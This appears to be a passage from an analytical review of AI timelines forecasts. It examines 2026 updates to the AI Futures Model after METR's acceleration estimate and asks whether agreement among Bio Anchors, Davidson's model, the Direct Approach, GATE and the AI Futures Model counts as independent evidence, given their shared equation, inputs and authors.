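The first update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was based mostly on new data. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The forecasters shortened their estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 because of METR's newer measurements. Kokotajlo also used his judgment to lower the required horizon from three years to one.

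By August the group had accepted two of the objections. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and that disagreement over superexponential growth led to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They gave uplift the most weight.

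A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. With uplift now at *U₀*, a doubling time of *T* months, and uplift at the automated coder of *U₁*, the wait is

*T* × log₂((*U₁* − 1) ÷ (*U₀* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The current uplift is hard to measure. METR had found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downward, while an Anthropic staff survey gave 4. The same formula gives May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4. These dates span a much narrower range than the two decades that *d* can produce, but they leave out uncertainty about the doubling time.

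In the full model, each of the three methods supplies a requirement in effective compute, and the rest of the model stays the same. The group also began reporting effective compute on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and now extrapolates on that scale. The model converts between the two by a fixed rule that starts from the index's current value of 161 and its current growth of 15 points a year.

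The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also fixed an approximation in the conversion from dates to effective compute. The program had assumed that people alone produced current progress. If AI is already speeding up research, effective compute has grown faster than the program assumed, and each doubling of the horizon has required more of it. The old method therefore gave dates that were too early. The projections of compute and staff had not changed since December 2025. The new medians for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

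Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with their 2025 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

On November 10, 2026, less than three months after the August update, the group moved its dates much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would have been unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 2^0.8. That speedup came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose parameters were the most aggressive, had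 given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of its arrival before 2029. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
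|---|---|
| Linear extension of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The large change came from one new piece of data, METR's report, which the forecasters named as their biggest single source of evidence. The model's equations and parameter ranges stayed as they were in August, but the program discarded every simulation that did not match the reported acceleration. Such an acceleration was a tail outcome even under Kokotajlo's parameters, so the February 2027 date rests on the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed to predict the present. Also requiring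 a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 gave a later date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. METR's own range is also wide, corresponding to a 1.2- to 2.4-fold acceleration under the same 80% share.

Two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) objected to the new forecast in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but he argued that the METR report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts in every field, because it may require data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. The AI Futures Model treats that step as further progress along the same scale of effective compute. Tadepalli also thought that more compute for experiments probably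 drove some of the acceleration. METR had found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it, but experiment compute is a separate input in the group's equations. If experiment compute explains part of what METR credited to AI, the program kept the wrong simulations.

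## Whether the models' agreement is independent evidence

The forecasts described so far fall into two groups. Bio Anchors had a median of 2052 and Davidson's model a median of 2043. The later forecasts lie around 2030: 2029 in Epoch's Direct Approach, about 2030 in Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, late 2030 for an automated coder in the AI Futures Model of December 2025, and 2034 in GATE. The forecasts are partly independent, to a degree that differs between the two groups. The agreement among the later ones is therefore stronger evidence than Cotra's report alone, but weaker than if every team had worked from its own evidence.

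The models also agree less than their dates suggest, because the dates refer to different events. An automated coder replaces the programmers at one company, while full automation in GATE covers every task in the economy, including physical work. If one forecaster gives a year for the first event and another gives a similar year for the second, they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

### What each model took from Bio Anchors

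The table compares the four later models with Bio Anchors, part by part. "Copied" means the modelers kept the number or formula, or took it from another model in the same lineage. "Re-estimated" means they measured the same quantity again, and "replaced" means they used a different method.

| Part | Full Takeoff Model | Direct Approach | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | Copied, with two edits | Replaced | Copied | Replaced |
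| Spending | Replaced | Re-estimated | Replaced | Replaced |
| Price-performance | Replaced | Re-estimated | Copied from Davidson | Replaced |
| Algorithmic progress | Copied into a new equation | Re-estimated | Re-estimated | Re-estimated |
| Effective-compute equation | Copied | Copied | Copied | Copied |

The AI Futures Model is marked "replaced" for both spending and price-performance because it projects the leading company's compute directly. Some other cells were also close calls. Davidson, for example, put price-performance into a new equation but fitted it to data that agreed with Cotra's rate.

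Eight of the table's 20 cells are copies, four of them in the bottom row. No two models share all their inputs, and only the equation appears in every model. Counting cells understates the overlap because Epoch AI made the new estimates for both the Direct Approach and GATE, so two "re-estimated" cells can reflect the judgment of one small group.

### Numbers, data, equations and people

The most direct way for two models to share an error is to use the same number. Davidson's model and GATE both use Cotra's compute requirement, which includes Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. In one clear case, a copied number has already put the same error in two forecasts. Cotra assumed that algorithms improve about 1.3-fold a year, Davidson kept her rate for consistency, and the measured rate turned out to be about threefold.

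Modelers can also estimate a quantity separately and still depend on the same source of data. Davidson estimated the return to hardware research from Epoch's records of graphics processors, and GATE reused his estimate. Epoch's own earlier hardware research also supports the projection in the Direct Approach. The recalculations by Crox and Alexander depend heavily on Epoch's threefold figure for algorithms, and the AI Futures Model depends in a similar way on data from METR. Sharing a measurement does less harm than sharing a guess, because a good measurement improves every model that uses it. But if the source measured the wrong thing, for example if the threefold figure mixes better algorithms with better training data, every model that uses the measurement shares the mistake.

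All five models also share the equation *E = S × P × A* and the assumptions behind it, which Davidson spelled out in the summary that Open Philanthropy published. The first is that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. The second is that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods, without a new paradigm. The third is that data and training environments are not separate inputs.

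Models that share an equation can reveal only some kinds of mistake, but they can still produce different dates. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published three forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder, all based on the same code but with each forecaster's own parameters and adjustments. The medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. The 90th-percentile dates were much further apart: April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

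The people behind these models overlap as well. Epoch's staff coded Davidson's model and built both the Direct Approach and GATE. In his Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson thanks Cotra for feedback, along with Carlsmith, whose brain estimate he had inherited, and Besiroglu and Erdil, who later worked on GATE. He also thanks Lifland and Kokotajlo, who went on to build the AI Futures Model. He credits Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, with introducing many of the core ideas.

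This list is weak evidence of shared opinions, since it also includes Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn, who both criticized Bio Anchors. Deference is a more direct problem. Kokotajlo had to estimate how quickly AI's boost to programmers was growing, and surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the boost (measured as uplift minus 1) doubled about every 3.5 months. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo used five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt it was growing more slowly. Lifland's own forecast uses the same model, so his opinion affects two of the three published dates, though the equations don't show this.

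### The effective number of forecasts

A standard piece of statistics shows how much such links matter. Suppose *n* forecasts are equally uncertain, each with a standard error of *σ* years, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's mistake tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average forecast is

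*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

If the errors were independent, the variance would be *σ*² ÷ *n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be as informative as the *n* correlated ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation *ρ* | Five models count as | Ten models count as | Standard error of the average of five, if each has 10 years |
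|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 years |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 years |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 7.7 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |

As the number of models *n* grows, the effective number of independent models approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between them. If the correlation is 0.5, any number of models counts as at most two independent ones. Another model from the same line therefore adds little evidence, while a single forecast from a different line can add a lot.

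No one has measured *ρ* for these models, so the table is only an illustration. Measuring it would take many forecasts with known outcomes, and none of the models' main date forecasts has a known outcome yet.

The formula also assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, which is false here. Suppose that Bio Anchors, Davidson's model and GATE, which share a requirement, correlate at 0.8 with one another, and that every other pair correlates at 0.3. The effective number is then *n*² divided by the sum of the entries in the correlation matrix, or 25 ÷ 14, which is about 1.8. The best possible weighting gives the Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model each about 2.4 times the weight of any other model, but raises the effective number only to 1.9. These correlations are invented, but the result is typical when every pair shares something.

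### A shared error in the requirement

The size of a common error in years depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the requirement is too high by three orders of magnitude (OOM), every date that depends on it is too late by three divided by the yearly growth in OOM, which is

- 3 ÷ 0.56, or about 5.4 years, at the 3.6-fold growth that Alexander ascribed to Cotra and Davidson
- 3 ÷ 1.03, or about 2.9 years, at the measured 10.7-fold growth.

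Averaging the models doesn't reduce this error, because it has the same sign in all of them. Three orders of magnitude is a modest error here, since Cotra's distribution spans about 22, GATE's stated range spans eight, and the two medians Davidson tried were five apart.

The same figures can be used to estimate *ρ*, the correlation between the models' errors. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own, and *ρ* is the shared variance divided by the total variance. If both parts are typically 5.4 years, *ρ* is 0.5. If each model's own part is only 2.7 years, *ρ* is 0.8. At the faster growth rate the shared part shrinks to 2.9 years, and if the models' own errors stayed at 5.4, *ρ* would fall to about 0.2. Those errors would probably shrink too, since many of them are also errors about amounts of compute, so *ρ* would fall by less.

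Fast growth brings the models' dates closer together whether or not the models agree about anything else. If two forecasters set their requirements at 10³¹ and 10³⁶ FLOP, they differ by a factor of 100,000. Their dates are nine years apart at 3.6-fold annual growth, but less than five years apart at 10.7-fold. Similar dates around 2030 are therefore weak evidence about whose requirement is right.

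In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander was bothered that Cotra's estimates of a single parameter spanned 17 orders of magnitude (OOM), yet four of her six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. Most of this convergence comes from dividing by the same growth rate. For example, the short-horizon and medium-horizon medians differ by a factor of 3,000, or 3.5 OOM, but at the 0.42 OOM a year used in the earlier worked example, that is a difference of only eight years.

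### Dates in the 2040s and dates around 2030

Either of two inputs Davidson shared with Cotra, the compute requirement or her slow rate of algorithmic progress, could have put his date in the 2040s. Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude in his model, or correcting the algorithmic rate in the simple crossing-date calculation, gives a date of about 2034. The ten-year gap between his median and hers came from his new work on the growth side of his model. His forecast is therefore best read as a revision of hers.

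Other people had named similar dates without using Cotra's inputs. Astral Codex Ten listed the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus, also 2052, and the median of 2062 from a survey of 352 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues. The Metaculus forecasters could have read Cotra's report, but the experts answered before it existed. However, the experts' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded, and a survey of opinions doesn't show what those opinions were based on.

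Yudkowsky suspected that the forecasts agreed out of habit. He cited Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put strong AI about 30 years away. Cotra's date was 32 years away. Vernor Vinge had given 30 years in 1993, though he may have been joking, and Moravec gave 22 in 1988. Barnett tested the law with a regression on a collection of past predictions, and the law fitted poorly. It looked better when he dropped the predictions later than 2100, a choice he called very arbitrary, and the median distance was then 25 years. The evidence for the law is mixed, but if it is true, forecasts are linked in a way that comparing their inputs would not show.

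The dates around 2030 were five to ten years away when the modelers published them, so they don't fit Platt's Law. They also come from different requirements. Epoch derived one from language-model scaling laws, Crox measured one upward from the AI of 2024, the AI Futures Project extrapolated one from time horizons, and only GATE still used Cotra's.

Growth data are a more plausible common cause. When Epoch revised its figures for spending and algorithms in October 2023, the median of the Direct Approach moved from 2036 to 2029, although the compute requirement did not change. Crox's dates also depend on Epoch's growth rates. If the true rate of algorithmic progress were 1.3-fold rather than threefold, the simple crossing date would be 2039 rather than 2032. This mistake would affect the AI Futures Model less, because an error in a steady growth rate cancels out in that model.

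GATE's forecast is close to the others for a worse reason. Its compute requirement was never converted to 2025 algorithms, which makes the date later, while its planner invests an enormous amount early, which makes the date earlier. These two large departures from reality offset each other, so GATE's agreement with the other forecasts doesn't corroborate them.

Some of the agreement is reasonable, because all of these forecasters watched the same AI systems improve quickly between 2022 and 2026, and people who see the same strong evidence should move their forecasts in the same direction. But that evidence should be counted only once, even if several models reflect it.

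### Tests from climate modeling

Climate scientists have studied this problem for longer, because their research groups borrow one another's code and build on one another's earlier models. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman found that most models in a new international collection were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. They argued that this dependence makes the collection as a whole harder to interpret and goes largely unnoticed.

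*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz et al., 2019) reviews ways to measure this problem. One is to trace the models' ancestry, as the table of inherited parts does for the AI models. Another is to compare the models' errors against observations, which can also reveal dependence that nobody documented. For the AI models, the second method can be applied only to their inputs. Cotra and Davidson made the same error on algorithmic progress, while Epoch's Direct Approach, which used a newer measurement, came much closer. Three models and one input are too few to calculate a correlation.

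In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked the more basic question of when agreement among models makes a prediction more likely to be true. One sufficient condition is that at least one of the models is probably right, since a prediction they all share is then probably right too. She concluded that the climate models of the time didn't meet the conditions she considered. For AI timelines, this condition would hold if the five models covered the main ways that AI might develop. But they all use the same equation, so if it is badly wrong, they may all be wrong.

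A practical version of these tests is to replace a part the models share with a plausible alternative and check whether their forecast dates still agree. Several forecasters have done this, though usually for other reasons.

| Swapped part | Model | Date before | Date after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement lowered by five OOM | Full Takeoff Model (simulations) | 2043 | 2034 |
| Requirement measured from 2024 systems | Full Takeoff Model (website settings) | 2040 | 2032 |
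| Growth rates from Epoch's data | Full Takeoff Model (website settings) | 2040 | 2034 |
| Growth rates from superforecasters | Bio Anchors | 2050 | About 2090 |
| Growth in spending and algorithms from superforecasters | Direct Approach | 2036 | 2065 |

The dates in the 2040s fail this test, since every swap moves them out of that decade. When the Direct Approach and Bio Anchors both use the superforecasters' inputs, their dates differ by about 25 years, more than before the swap. The models' different compute requirements did matter here, because when growth is slow, any difference in compute takes many years to cover.

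Changing a model's inputs is informative only if the changes are as large as the real uncertainty. In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander changed several of Cotra's settings at once. He reweighted the anchors, cut the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with a halving time of 1.5 years, and slower hardware progress, with a halving time of 3.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much.

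Two of those changes partly offset each other. Compared with Cotra's rate of about 1.3-fold a year, the faster algorithms add about 0.09 OOM a year to growth, and the slower hardware removes about 0.03. The test looked reassuring because his fastest rate for algorithms, the input that mattered most, was 0.2 OOM a year, while the measured rate is 0.48.

The AI Futures Project made the most deliberate swap in August 2026, when it set the requirement for an automated coder in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, and kept the rest of the model fixed. The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues called "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts". Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had "independently" given basically the same answer, since he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. He added that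 a fourth method, comparing real progress with the AI 2027 scenario, gave a similar date of mid-2027, assuming progress at 75% of the scenario's pace.

This agreement is better evidence than agreement between Bio Anchors and Davidson's model, because the forecasters changed the most uncertain input three times. It is still not fully independent, because the same people chose all the parameters. Lifland and colleagues say they may have been biased toward confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The group also wrote the AI 2027 scenario.

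The methods also share data. The uplift estimate uses surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the revenue estimate uses the revenue of the leading AI company, for which the forecasters give Anthropic as an example. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. The forecasters expected that growth to slow soon, and chose five- to sevenfold as their median for current growth. The judgment they had to add to the data is about as large as the differences the comparison was meant to detect.

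All three methods also feed into the same simulation of how AI speeds up research, which is the part that failed. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress implied a speedup that was very unlikely even under the most aggressive version of the model. The agreement between the three requirements did not reveal this problem, because none of the swaps had changed the simulation. The November update from Lifland and colleagues again uses several forecasting methods, most of which depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. One of the methods is a toy model by Davidson, so the exchange between the two groups has continued.

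The most useful swap would put the Bio Anchors compute requirement into the AI Futures Model. Halstead has said this is possible, but the group hasn't published such a run. As a rough substitute, the simple formula gives 2032 when it uses the measured growth rates and the requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP that Davidson took from Cotra. The AI Futures Model gave late 2030 in December 2025, for an easier milestone. So the swap changes the date fairly little, but largely because growth is fast, not because the two methods agree on how much compute AGI needs.

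### Objections to the common framework

Changing a model's inputs can't reveal a mistake that every model contains. Yudkowsky made that kind of objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a dialogue with earlier forecasters. He began with Moravec, who had extrapolated computing power to predict human-level AI for 2010. In 2008, computers reached the level Moravec had projected, but human-level AI didn't follow. Cotra answers that Moravec left out the computing power needed for training.

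Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He argued that forecasters don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, so comparing the two gives no information: "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought FLOP was no better a basis for comparison.

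His second argument concerns *A*, the algorithmic multiplier. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, then by 2021 they were about 50 times more efficient than in 2006. Researchers using the methods of 2006, before the rise of deep learning, should then have been able to match the AI of 2021 with 50 times as much compute. Yudkowsky considered this absurd. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, by some route that used computing power differently.

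An experiment with chess programs supports part of this. Paul Christiano, Cotra's technical advisor, looked at what it would take to win the 1995 computer chess championship. A modern program could have won with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the winner's cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more. But algorithms mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old ones basically could not scale up to it. The multiplier makes sense for repeating an old achievement with new methods. Cotra's requirement is the compute that 2020 methods would need for an achievement nobody had yet made, so the multiplier would have to hold for scaling old methods up to a new achievement. Davidson's model and GATE reuse both that definition and the number.

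Defenders of the framework had two main replies. Shulman pointed out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so compute deserved the most attention. He thought researchers usually find new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, noted that if this is right, the brain gives an upper limit on the compute needed, since engineers would match the brain when they had as much compute as it uses, or earlier if evolution's method was wasteful. She also found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms.

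Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He thought a new paradigm was possible but would not confidently expect one to dominate by 2040.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that Bio Anchors was an elaborate wrapper around the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Cotra's model gave a 34% chance of TAI by 2100 with no improvement in hardware, 52% with an improvement of about three orders of magnitude, and 78% with her full projection. The complaint is fair for the long-run probabilities. Each further order of magnitude of cheap compute covers a little more of a very wide distribution of possible compute requirements, so the probability for 2100 depends on how long the improvement lasts.

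The objection is much weaker against dates around 2030, because in the models those dates come long before hardware approaches its limits. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the result depended on a forecast of algorithmic progress that Cotra had researched little. Both Cotra and Davidson went wrong by relying on that forecast.

Alexander returned to these arguments in 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, where he argued that the framework had held up well but its inputs had failed. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more compute, and better algorithms had acted like a multiplier on it. Correcting two of Cotra's inputs gives a forecast that would have looked remarkable in 2020. He admitted that her choice of anchors might have worked by luck, and called this "still hard to tell". Alexander also co-wrote AI 2027, whose team built the latest model in this line, so his defense doesn't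 come from outside the group.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes Alexander's reading of events, arguing that the arrival of models that use more compute while answering was exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. A commenter replied that using more compute while answering had given about two years of progress almost for free but would soon cost more than hiring people, so it couldn't replace growth in training compute for long.

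Davidson's 2023 model further weakens the essay's point. Developers in the model can trade training compute for compute used when an AI system answers, as they later could in GATE. Bio Anchors left out this shift, but modelers could represent it without abandoning effective compute.

The essay's criticism of averaging is stronger. Multiplying rough guesses is safe when each is off by about a factor of two and the errors are unrelated. Five such guesses give a combined error of less than a factor of five. Averaging several methods helps in the same way if the process that generates them is sound. But if one person's misunderstanding affects all the anchors, the average contains it too. This is the same reasoning as the effective-number formula, applied to Cotra's six anchors instead of five models. The essay takes the evolution anchor, in which nearly all the computation belongs to nematode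 worms, as a sign that the process was unsound. This argument is weaker, because Cotra used the anchor mainly as a near upper bound and gave it a tenth of the weight.

Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050, and most forecasters now do too, so events have favored him on the direction of the error. So far they have also supported Cotra's method, since developers reached the AI of 2026 by scaling up and refining deep learning. Yudkowsky's success shows that the framework could err in a way its users had underestimated, but he gave no distribution of his own, so there is no rival date to compare with theirs.

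His first argument is weaker against the AI Futures Model than his second. The model needs no estimate of the brain, so an error in the brain comparison would change the dates from Bio Anchors, Davidson's model and GATE but not its own. It also extrapolates over a shorter distance, roughly four to seven OOM from present systems in the earlier worked example, compared with 12.5 OOM from GPT-3 to Davidson's requirement. A change of method can affect its forecast too, because METR's measurements record a faster trend whatever its cause.

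The model still converts each measurement into an amount of effective compute and assumes that capability will keep rising along that scale. Lifland and colleagues, who built the model, now report progress on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, partly because the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The model keeps the assumption, though, because it converts between the index and effective compute by a fixed rule.

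Forecasters can allow for a shared mistake by giving less confident forecasts than their simulations produce. In August 2026, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because the model leaves out some factors, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.
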